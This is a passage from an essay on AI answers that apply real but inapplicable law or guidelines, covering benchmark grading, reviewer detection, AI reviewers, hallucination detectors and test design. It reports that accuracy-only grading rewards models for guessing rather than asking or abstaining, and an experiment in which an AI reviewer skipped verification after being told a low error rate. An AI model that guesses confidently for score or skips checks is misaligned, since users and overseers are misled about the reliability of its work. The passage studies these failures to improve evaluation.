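Kalai and colleagues' analysis also leaves out cases where the prompt lacks the deciding fact. In their example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it can't classify that answer, or the answer to the tenant who never mentions a location.

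### What do graders reward?

Kalai and colleagues' other argument is about what happens after pre-training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including a request for clarification. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was partial.

In the invented appeal example, a user who doesn't mention the parties has a 70% chance of needing the 30-day answer. Under the usual grading, giving that answer scores 0.7 points on average, while asking who the parties are scores zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would average 0.7 − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2 points, so asking would score higher.

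*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this incentive on 4,326 factual questions. Four leading models answered each question twice and withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score under a rule that deducts a point for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the more careful system. The experiment measures the incentive but not how much it has shaped the models people use.

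Grading of this kind probably contributes to inapplicable content. It rewards a model for giving the default variant instead of asking when the prompt lacks the deciding fact, and for guessing a likely variant instead of saying it doesn't know when it never learned the right one. It is a poor explanation when the user has stated the context and the model knows the right rule, because the usual grading gives no credit for the 30-day answer to the veteran.

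Penalties for wrong answers also help only if the model is unsure. With the example's probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two independent answers agree 54% of the time, and in 91% of those matching pairs the answer is "30 days". The answers that pass a check for agreement would therefore mostly be the default. Such a check would also have missed the hundreds of wrong answers that models repeated in Feng's yes/no tests on Medicaid.

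Often the best response is a conditional answer rather than a guess or a refusal. "You have 30 days, or 60 if a federal agency is a party" is useful even to someone who didn't mention the parties. If the answer key contains only one number, whether this response earns a point depends on how strict the grader is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are too few categories.

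Post-training also uses ratings from people who compare answers, which Kalai and colleagues' analysis of benchmarks doesn't cover. Raters may prefer a complete, confident answer over a clarifying question or a list of conditions, especially if they can't tell which rule applies. Their nationality may matter too, because an American rater could find US medical advice more familiar and score it higher. Both ideas are conjecture. The French company Mistral's model followed US brain-scan guidelines as often as OpenAI's did, but this doesn't show whether raters' nationality matters, because a company's raters may live outside its home country.

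It is also unknown whether reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful outputs, strengthens the preference for new law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* lists this among the things its experiments can't establish. Researchers could test the influence of raters directly by post-training two copies of the same model on ratings of the same answers, one copy on ratings from the United States and the other on ratings from France, and comparing which country's guidelines each copy follows when the prompt names neither.

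## Why do reviewers and automatic checks miss it?

A careful reviewer checks a legal answer by looking up the source, reading it, and considering whether the answer makes sense. The veteran's 30-day answer passes all three checks. The table compares it with two other wrong answers to the same question, both invented.

| Answer | Does the source exist? | Does it say this? | Does the text read well? | Does the source govern this case? |
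|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rule 4(z) gives you 45 days" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives you 45 days" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives you 30 days" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The 30-day answer fails only the last check. To run that check, a reviewer has to know that the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency and that suing one changes the deadline. Neither fact is in the cited paragraph. The same happens outside law. A French doctor can confirm that a US guideline exists and recommends a CT scan, and a programmer can find a function in a library's current documentation even though the project uses an older release.

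Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The tools might cite a real case that doesn't support the answer, which a lawyer can discover by reading the case. But if a tool accurately described a Kansas decision, checking the description against the decision would only confirm that the description was accurate, even though the decision doesn't bind Missouri courts.

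Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule on AI that, like Florida's, focuses on invented material. It requires filers to review AI-assisted documents carefully and to ensure that the documents contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material" (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). A repealed statute is neither fabricated nor fictitious, although the general duty of careful review could still cover it.

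### Where "jurisdictional slippage" comes from

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, writes that a New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem with AI-generated filings. The phrase comes from Lebovits (2026), *AI and the Courts*, an article that a New York judge wrote for the state bar association. Lebovits lists it last among five things to look for when reviewing AI-generated text, but doesn't call it a major problem or estimate how common it is.

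For Lebovits, slippage can mean ignoring controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court. It can also mean treating a federal or another state's standard of review as New York law. Williams mentions only the missing decisions and classifies slippage as an error of omission. The document gives no sign of what is missing, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

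Another state's standard presented as New York law is inapplicable content. Unlike a missing case, it is visible in the draft, but the reviewer still needs New York's own standard to see that it is wrong, so much of Williams's argument also applies here. Lebovits's advice to confirm all cited material, including familiar legal standards, would help if the reviewer compares the standard with New York law, but not if the reviewer compares it only with the source the draft cites.

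### Asking and recognizing

A reviewer catches inapplicable content by asking whether the source governs the case and then recognizing that it doesn't. If *a* is the chance of asking, and *r* is the chance of recognizing the mismatch after asking, then:

*P(caught)* = *a* × *r*

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that reviewers ask whether the cited law applies 20% of the time, and recognize a mismatch in 60% of the cases where they ask. They would catch 12% of these errors. Legal training that raised recognition to 90% would raise the total only to 18%, while a form that made them ask every time would raise it to 60% without further training. If the error were an invented case instead, reviewers might check for it 95% of the time and recognize it 95% of the time when they checked, because checking that a case exists is routine and a database gives a clear answer. They would then catch about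 90% of invented cases.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If the two work independently, at least one catches the error 23% of the time. If they follow the same checklist, so that either both ask the question or neither does, the chance falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.4²), or about 17%.

Extra time may not help much either. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how much time AI saves, models checking as a search. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. This chance approaches 100% as the reviewer keeps looking, which is reasonable for an error like a wrong total. But if only 20% of reviewers ever ask the relevant question, the chance becomes 0.2 × (1 − e^(−*V*/κ)) and can't exceed 20%. If κ is five minutes, a 15-minute review catches 19% of errors, and a 30-minute review catches just under 20%.

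Asking a model directly which law applies doesn't guarantee the right answer. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-4o acted as the judge in a dispute over which state's law applied to an accident. One relevant fact was whether both parties lived in the same state at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made a mistake about this shared home state in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. One decision, for instance, relied on where the parties lived by the time of the trial. These figures cover only wrong decisions, so they don't give an error rate, and GPT-4o is an older model.

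### The Moses illusion

Psychologists have studied a similar oversight. When asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarizes their experiments, in which participants answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they had the relevant knowledge and knew in advance that some questions might be unanswerable.

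Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. In a third study, they varied the wrong name. People were more likely to miss the error when the wrong name was closely related to the right one, and the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon.

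Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether politeness or lack of effort could explain the illusion, in four experiments with more than 900 people in total. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and every question included an option to say that it had no answer. In the first experiment, 98 students missed the distortion 49% of the time. In the second, participants missed it 52% of the time even on questions where a separate check showed that they knew the underlying facts.

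In the third experiment, 315 students received a flat payment, and some could also win or lose money on each answer. Students who received only the flat payment missed the distortion in 9.6 of the 20 distorted questions on average. Those with 15 cents at stake per question missed it in 8.9, and those with 30 cents at stake missed it in 8.1. The 30-cent stake reduced the illusion by only about 16%. But the most anyone could win was €12, and a lawyer who risks a client's case has a much stronger reason to be careful.

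The leading explanation is that people only roughly compare a question with what they remember. *The Moses illusion* quotes an account by Park and Reder in which the reader first notices a possible mismatch and only then inspects the question closely. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received divine commands involving water, so reading "Moses" in place of "Noah" rarely triggers the inspection. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also links the illusion to how close the wrong word is in meaning to the right one.

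Inapplicable content is usually very similar to the right answer. The 30-day and 60-day deadlines come from the same rule, and New York's Medicaid limit is the same kind of number as New Mexico's. A reviewer who knows the right rule could overlook the wrong one for the same reason people overlook Moses. This is an analogy, though, because participants in these experiments answered quick trivia questions and didn't check sources. A reviewer who never learned the 60-day rule has a different problem, because they can't recall it however carefully they read.

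Experts miss fewer errors in their own field, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, and according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, expertise weakens the illusion. An article in The Conversation gives the example of a question that describes water as containing "two atoms of helium". Biology graduate students were less likely than history graduate students to answer such questions, but some still did.

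*Memory and the Moses illusion* reports experiments in which people were better at catching distorted details when distortions were more common. If the same is true of document review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them. The total number they miss could still fall.

Early language models had the same weakness. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that one version of GPT-3 missed the distortion 72% of the time, and *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that ChatGPT tended to miss wrong words that were close in meaning to the right ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes the mistake to early or smaller models. Current models probably recognize the famous Moses question, but that is little evidence that they would notice an unfamiliar mismatch in a legal brief.

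### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyzes, gives some evidence of it among business consultants. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
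| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

In a study that first appeared in 2023, consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and were wrong more often, and those who also received an overview of how to write prompts did worst. Excessive trust is one possible explanation, but Lijo points out that someone with an accurate view of GPT-4 might also check very little if a wrong answer in an experiment has no consequences for them. The results don't show whether the wrong answers were inapplicable or wrong in some other way.

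A written policy doesn't necessarily change this behavior. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

Inapplicable content could make automation bias worse because reviewers may never learn that they missed it. Suppose 10% of a tool's drafts contain an inapplicable rule and reviewers catch 12% of those errors, as in the earlier example. They will see a problem in only 1.2% of drafts. If they judge the tool by the errors they find, they will think its error rate is about one-eighth of what it is, and may check even less.

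### Two tests of AI reviewers

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer's checking depends on the error rate it expects. Each draft listed revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter ending June 30, 2026. Some drafts contained one wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole draft. In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 defective drafts for each number.

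| Lookups | Defective drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Reading the draft without looking anything up never exposed the planted error. Three of the five kinds of error were inapplicable content: real figures from an earlier period, from the year to date instead of the quarter, or from another company. The other two were swapped digits and a miscalculated margin.

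The reviewer caught another company's figure most often, in 89% of cases across the settings with at least one lookup, compared with 44–67% for the other kinds. That figure appeared twice in the draft, once under each company, which gave the reviewer a clue that a figure from an earlier quarter doesn't provide. Inapplicable content may therefore be fairly easy to catch when it conflicts with something else in the document, as an undefined guarantor does in a contract for website design.

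In another part, the reviewer chose how much to check. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client meant 10 hours of lost time. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 ÷ 600). When the prompt accurately gave the error rate as 2%, three in four reviews included no lookups. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and from 10% upward all of them did.

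Lijo then stated the error rate in the prompt as 3%, when it was actually 30% (12 of 40 drafts). The reviewing model looked up nothing for 29 of the drafts, and 9 of the 12 errors reached the client. No errors reached the client when the prompt contained the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, since 7 errors still reached the client. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified but then checked nothing.

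Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. In the detection model's terms, recognition was perfect, and every failure came from not asking. Skipping the check was also reasonable at a 3% false rate, because it loses 18 minutes on average, while a full check takes 27. The experiment covers a single model whose prompt stated how much time was at stake, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

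The mistake was also easier to recognize than inapplicable content usually is, because a lookup showed the right company's figure. But a lawyer who looks up the source cited for the 30-day deadline will find a rule that agrees with the draft.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that the paper needed. In one case, he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers hid unfavorable results.

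An answer that gives an inapplicable rule often leaves something out too. The 30-day answer omits the exception for federal agencies, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the exception would see no reason to question the answer. Litvak's results suggest that AI reviewers would have difficulty catching this kind of error, but they don't measure it directly because the planted errors didn't include true statements taken from another study.

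The catch rates also don't account for false alarms. GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right. A user would have to sort through about 50 comments per paper.

Neither test isolates inapplicable content. Lijo's mixes it with ordinary mistakes, and Litvak's has no such category.

### Checking whether a citation supports a claim

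*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of legal citations, comes closer. Verma gave models a passage from a court opinion or legal brief and the text of the source it cited, then asked whether the source supported the passage. For some passages, Verma had replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. The table shows the range of rates at which 14 combinations of models and settings caught these changes.

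| Change to the citation | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Models almost always noticed when a source was unrelated to the claim, but did much worse when it was on the right topic. Verma found that they often accepted a page because it discussed the same subject, even though it didn't support the claim. They also made this mistake when the text was in the prompt and they didn't have to remember or find anything. Similarly, people often miss the error when asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, but notice it when the question names Nixon.

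More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 at high effort still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Telling models to check that the cited page supported the claim helped them catch more wrong pages, but they also rejected more valid citations. The same trade-off appeared between models. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in court opinions, 61%, but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of valid citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages.

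Verma's test measures whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the source governs the case. If a brief in a New York court cited a California decision and described it accurately, the correct answer on this test would be that the citation is on point.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces a broader test with 1,300 excerpts and five types of error: nonexistent citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misrepresented holdings. None of these types covers a real case that the brief describes accurately but that doesn't govern the dispute. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one.

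These agents relied partly on CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out, it contains no information on whether a precedent is still good law. An agent could use it to confirm that an overruled case exists and that the brief describes it accurately, but would need another source to learn that it had been overruled. People without a lawyer face the same obstacle if they can't afford a commercial legal database.

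### Detectors that compare answers or check claims

One way to look for hallucinations without a database is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This can work for fabrication because invented details often vary. If a model picks at random from 20 invented case names, five answers will almost never agree. But a model that gives the 30-day default with a probability of 95% will give it five times in a row 77% of the time, and in those cases this check will treat the answer as reliable.

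The method can also flag a right answer. Suppose that in another case the model gives the right deadline only 60% of the time. Five answers will all be right just 8% of the time, so the method will usually report a problem. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and it can consistently give a default answer in a case where that answer doesn't apply.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reused 300 model-written case descriptions from an older dataset, which had labeled hallucinations by comparing two outputs. Agreement between outputs doesn't guarantee truth, so they checked every description against Westlaw by hand and corrected the labels where necessary.

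Other detectors split an answer into separate claims and check each one against a reference. Suppose a chatbot tells the veteran: "You lost a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period for civil appeals, so you have 30 days." A detector could extract three claims:

- The user lost a civil case against the Department. This matches the question.
- Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day period for civil appeals. This matches the rule.
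- The user has 30 days to appeal. This is false, but the claim no longer mentions the Department. A search for the usual time to appeal a civil judgment will seem to confirm it.

When the detector split the answer into claims, it dropped the fact that the case was against a federal agency. If the last claim were "someone who lost a civil case against a federal agency has 30 days to appeal", a search would be more likely to find the exception. But the detector would still miss the error if its reference contained only the paragraph with the 30-day period.

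A second model can fail as a checker if it has the same default answer as the first. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions about deadlines wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will correctly answer nine in ten of the questions that the first gets wrong. If both get the same questions wrong because both default to 30 days, the second model will approve every error.

Models from different companies share some defaults. In Bazerbachi and colleagues' brain-scan test, three models each departed from the US guideline in only 3 of 30 cases when the prompt didn't name a guideline, so all three must have followed it in at least 21 of the same cases. A doctor in Lille who compared their answers in those cases would have found complete agreement on US practice.

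A different model can help a lot with other kinds of error. In Litvak's test, pooling the general-purpose models raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 91, while running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Litvak didn't vary the temperature, which might have produced more varied results. The gain came from different models catching different errors, so it would probably be smaller for a rule or guideline that they all treat as the default.

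## How can inapplicable content be measured?

The mix of questions in a test can hide inapplicable content, as with the scores on Chinese civil law. In an invented test, 100 questions are about a common context, A, and 100 are about a rare one, B. The model gets 90 of the A questions right. On the B questions, it gets 40 right, gives the answer for A 45 times, and makes some other mistake 15 times. Of its 60 wrong answers on B, 45 are answers for A, so the wrong-context share in B is 75%.

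If 90% of the questions were about A, overall accuracy would be (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 85%, even though the model gets most B questions wrong. The wrong-context share can also be misleading on its own, because a model with only four errors in B, three of them A's answer, would have the same share of 75%. It is better to report accuracy and the number of wrong-context answers separately for each context.

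### Choosing the variants

A test needs real variants that lead to different answers in the same case. Prior and colleagues had a language model write questions from successive versions of German statutes, and legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697 questions. Some amendments had changed only the wording, and some questions had the same answer under both versions. Others combined several questions into one or came with a wrong answer.

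In one example, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million. The company can recover only €1 million, but a model that applies current law will answer €1.2 million.

Old and new values in law are often the same, so a model that relied on the old rule would still score a point. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, tested models on 880 questions about amounts, rates and age limits in Norwegian law, and in 219 of them the previous value was the same as the right one. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, filtered out such questions about French tax law by checking whether the right value still appeared in the current text of the legal article.

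### Recording the context and swapping it

The next step is to record every fact that decides the answer, including any that the question leaves out. For the Medicaid questions, Feng had to specify the state, the month, and whether each limit included a standard five-point allowance. Official sources report the limits both with and without it.

Many benchmarks include questions that are too vague to determine which answer applies. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) examined two sets of questions about pictures and found that 59% of one set and 47% of the other were ambiguous, usually because they didn't specify a place, a time or which property they were asking about. For example, one question asks how big a plant can become, without specifying height or diameter. A model can give a valid answer to such a question and still be marked wrong.

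Once the context is recorded, researchers can build context swaps, which change only the context that governs a question and check that the answer changes as it should. Feng's test is a swap across 51 jurisdictions. The two appeal questions from Taranukhin and Shwartz form a smaller swap, replacing the Department of Veterans Affairs with a private company. A model that always answers "30 days" gets one of the two right but fails if they are scored as a pair. Researchers can also change an irrelevant fact, such as which federal agency is involved, and check that the answer stays the same.

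Swaps are harder to build in long documents. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports that changing only the dismissal date in employment judgments could make them contradict themselves, because a judgment might still mention a dismissal letter from the day before the original date. Some systems then correctly declined to answer, which made them look worse than they were. The researchers fixed this by shifting the dates of all earlier events by the same amount and scanning for leftover references to the old date. They also checked that the verdict changed exactly once, at the statutory time limit.

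How explicitly a question states its context also affects what it measures. Prior and colleagues put the date in the story and never mention that an older law might apply, so the model has to infer this from the date. As with the hints in the Chinese study, an explicit instruction to use the 2020 law could help distinguish errors caused by overlooking the date from those caused by missing knowledge.

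A question can also contain part of the answer. Cymbler and colleagues awarded points for citing the right article of the tax code, but 175 of their 209 questions already included the article's number. They therefore also reported a score based only on the value for the relevant date.

### Recognizing the other variant

Counting wrong-context answers requires a list of the values that are correct in other contexts, and the count depends heavily on how complete that list is. In Feng's test of 153 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 47 wrong answers that matched another state's limit and were the same on both tries, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 37. Many of these also matched an older figure for the right state, the same limit under the other reporting convention, or a national standard figure. Excluding those answers reduced the counts to 25 and 10. Excluding answers that matched any number in the right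 state's own records reduced them to 15 and 8.

The answers that dropped out were still wrong. As with Oklahoma's 41%, the longer list only changes which mistake they seem to show. The counts also depend on requiring the same answer twice. If one match in two tries is enough, they rise from 25 and 10 to 34 and 27.

In *GT-FENG*, Feng tested the effect of an incomplete list of known values by planting a value in the prompt, so that its source was known. For some questions, the planted value was the correct state's 2018 limit. When the list left out earlier years, about half of the answers that repeated the planted value matched nothing on the list. The other half matched another state's limit, so they looked as if the model had confused two states.

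A longer list also produces more matches by chance. Feng's correction for this is:

(*O* − *N*) ÷ (*W* − *N*)

*W* is the number of wrong answers, *O* is how many of them match only the contexts of interest, and *N* is how many would do so by chance. To estimate *N*, Feng shifts each wrong answer to nearby numbers and counts how often those match. In the invented example, *W* is 60 and *O* is 45. If nearby numbers match 12 times on average, the result is (45 − 12) ÷ (60 − 12), or about 0.69. A result of zero means the model's wrong answers match real values no more often than nearby numbers do.

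The measured rate of outdated answers can depend on how many old values count as a match. In Nicolaysen's results, models gave outdated answers more often, by 17.8 percentage points, on questions about values that took effect after their training data ended. But those questions also had more old values on record, about 8 to 10 on average compared with 6, so a guess was more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value for every question, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

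### Rare contexts and missing facts

A test needs enough questions about rare contexts to measure errors there. If only 10 of 100 questions were about B, the invented model would make about six errors in B, too few for a useful estimate of the wrong-context share. With 60 errors, an estimated share of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Researchers can split the questions evenly between A and B and still get a realistic overall score by weighting the two results by how common each context is in practice.

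Cymbler and colleagues dropped every question that any of eleven models answered correctly in four attempts without documents. The remaining questions are useful for comparing methods, but because they were chosen for models' failures, the scores (an average of 3.0% without documents) are a poor guide to ordinary error rates, as with *LexAgentHallu*.

Some questions should leave out the deciding fact, so that the right response is to ask for it or to give each answer with its condition. Yadav and colleagues calculated a reference answer for each reading of their financial questions and scored the basis that a response stated, so "14.72% a year in the Direct plan" can earn credit where a bare "14.72%" doesn't. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) tests whether shortened documents preserve the answers to questions. For policy questions, its grader must similarly fail a text that gives the right rule but doesn't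 identify the jurisdiction.

Each ambiguous question should have a second version that states the missing fact. A model that always asks for more information will then do well on the first version and badly on the second. Experts should also check that the first version is ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reviewed labels from a standard dataset and changed 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. It counts two readings as incompatible if accepting one answer makes the other false or inapplicable.

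### The claim-authority warrant framework

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose grading legal answers by checking whether each claim has "warrant", meaning that the law supports it in the user's situation. They write warrant as a relation *W(c, a, k)* between a claim *c*, an authority *a* (such as a statute or court decision), and a legal context *k*. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the type of user.

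A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it. Graders check only consequential claims, those that could change what the user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, while "deadlines can vary" usually isn't.

The framework distinguishes eight ways to fail:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
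|---|---|
| Existence | The cited case, rule or quotation doesn't exist. |
| Attribution | The source is real but doesn't support the claim. |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissent, a trial ruling or a secondary source as binding law. |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place, agency or court system. |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete or not yet in force. |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or a similar condition. |
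| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a false assumption in the question. |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although facts or authority are missing. |

The categories of jurisdiction, temporality and procedural posture cover much of the inapplicable content in law. The veteran's 30-day answer doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because the deadline depends on who the parties are.

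Graders then give each pair of a claim and an authority one of seven support labels:

- Direct support: the source states the claim, and its conditions hold in this case.
- Inferential support: the claim follows from the source by a legal step, such as applying a definition.
- Partial support: the source supports only a narrower claim.
- Contradiction: the source shows that the claim is false.
- No address: the source is on the right topic but doesn't cover the claim.
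- Out of scope: the source doesn't apply because of its place, date, court, stage or status.
- Unsettled: valid sources conflict, or none settles the question.

Inapplicable content can fall under different labels. A California ruling offered as binding in British Columbia is out of scope, but the veteran's 30-day answer gets partial support, so counting only the "out of scope" labels would miss it. The labels also don't establish that a claim is correct in another context. To establish that, a grader has to repeat the check in that context, as with the private-company version of the question.

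A separate score covers the response policy, meaning what the system does with the claims it can support. The six possible acts are to answer, narrow the claim, ask for a fact, warn, abstain, or correct a false premise, and a good response may combine several. The proposed measure is F1, which penalizes both missing and unneeded acts. If the ideal reply to the tenant narrows the claim, asks for a fact and warns, a reply that only asks scores 0.5, because it performs one of the three required acts and no unneeded ones.

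Taranukhin and Shwartz add veto rules for dangerous behavior. A response to a high-risk question gets zero for policy if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law. It gets limited credit if it asks a useful question but also overclaims, or refuses everything when it could have given a narrower answer. They also weight errors by risk. If a deadline has a weight of five and a background statement a weight of one, an answer with a wrong deadline and three correct background statements has an error rate of 5 ÷ 8, or 63%, instead of 25%. (These weights are invented.)

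### What the pilot can show

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions to try out the labels. Besides the two about appeals and the one from the tenant, the others covered the overruled *Casey* test, a bankruptcy deadline, and why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority.

Each question had three answers, all written by hand. One applied a default rule or assumption, one was a refusal, and one gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of claims and authorities.

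All 18 answers passed the checks that sources exist and are on topic. By the published labels, only seven passed on response policy: the six careful answers and the default answer to the question about a private company. The same 30-day rule therefore passed in only one of the two contexts. All six refusals failed on policy, although the little they said was accurate.

The pilot shows that the labels are usable and that an answer can pass a citation check while failing the fuller check. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the questions to expose this difference and wrote the answers themselves. It also provides no evidence that independent graders would agree on the labels, which is the main practical doubt about such a detailed scheme.

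Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest testing 20 to 50 questions on real systems next. They say the case for the framework would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed how systems rank or which faults graders find. A first full benchmark might have 250 questions and need roughly 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

### Disputed and outdated answer keys

Experts can disagree about whether an omission makes an answer inapplicable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored the same answer to a Thai bar exam question at 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but cited only the general provision, not the good-faith exception that decided the case. One examiner gave it minimal credit for that reason, while another considered the exception implicit.

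Other studies found moderate agreement. In *LegalScope* (2026), two Chinese lawyers graded the same answers. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for the relevance of citations and 0.56 for identifying the constraints in a case. Narrower questions should increase agreement, because "Does this answer apply the 2020 cap?" leaves less room for judgment than "How good is this analysis?" Where the law is unsettled, the answer key should record the disagreement, as the warrant framework does.

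Even an undisputed answer key goes out of date when the facts change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers can change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to these questions no longer matched what a web search found. One benchmark still listed China as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini lost points for giving up-to-date answers on 17–24% of these questions. The true figures may be somewhat lower or higher, because reviewers judged about 90% of the search results accurate.

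Stating a date in the question largely solves this problem. "What was the cap in March 2020?" has the same answer every year, and if the law changes again, researchers can add a new question and keep the old one. They also need to save a copy of each source as it stood on that date.

### Can a model do the grading?

Expert time is expensive, so many researchers have a language model compare each answer with a reference answer. This is risky when the grader has the same default as the model it grades. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested graders by replacing the reference answer with a different one. The graders followed the new reference almost perfectly when it matched what they had learned in training, but often failed to follow it when it conflicted. For this reason, Cymbler and colleagues used a program instead of a model grader to search responses for the right article and value.

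If a grader accepts a third of the invented model's 45 wrong-context answers in B, reported accuracy there rises from 40% to 55%, and the wrong-context share falls from 75% to 30 ÷ 45, or 67%. These grading errors inflate the model's score in the context where it does worst. To check for them, researchers could give the grader both the right answer and the default answer to each B question and see how often it accepts the default.

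General agreement between a model grader and a human expert doesn't rule out disagreement about whether an answer uses applicable content. Prior and colleagues had a lawyer check 192 answers that a Gemini model had graded. Agreement was 0.86 on whether the outcome was right but 0.55 on whether the answer used the right provisions. Agreement was also lower for questions governed by old law (0.70) than for those about recent amendments (0.82).

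Model graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. It wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%, which lowered measured accuracy from 72% to 62%. Some of the answers it failed were accurate but not specific enough. That strictness may be useful for questions with a missing fact.

A model grader's reliability can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), a model grader met the standard for replacing a human reviewer on German legal solutions written by people, but not on those written by models. A grader validated on student essays may therefore be unsuitable for testing chatbots.

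Using a panel of graders reduces some grading errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median score from three models by different developers, which limits the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient grader. But the median doesn't correct a mistake that two of the three graders share, such as accepting "30 days" for the veteran.

### Blanket caveats

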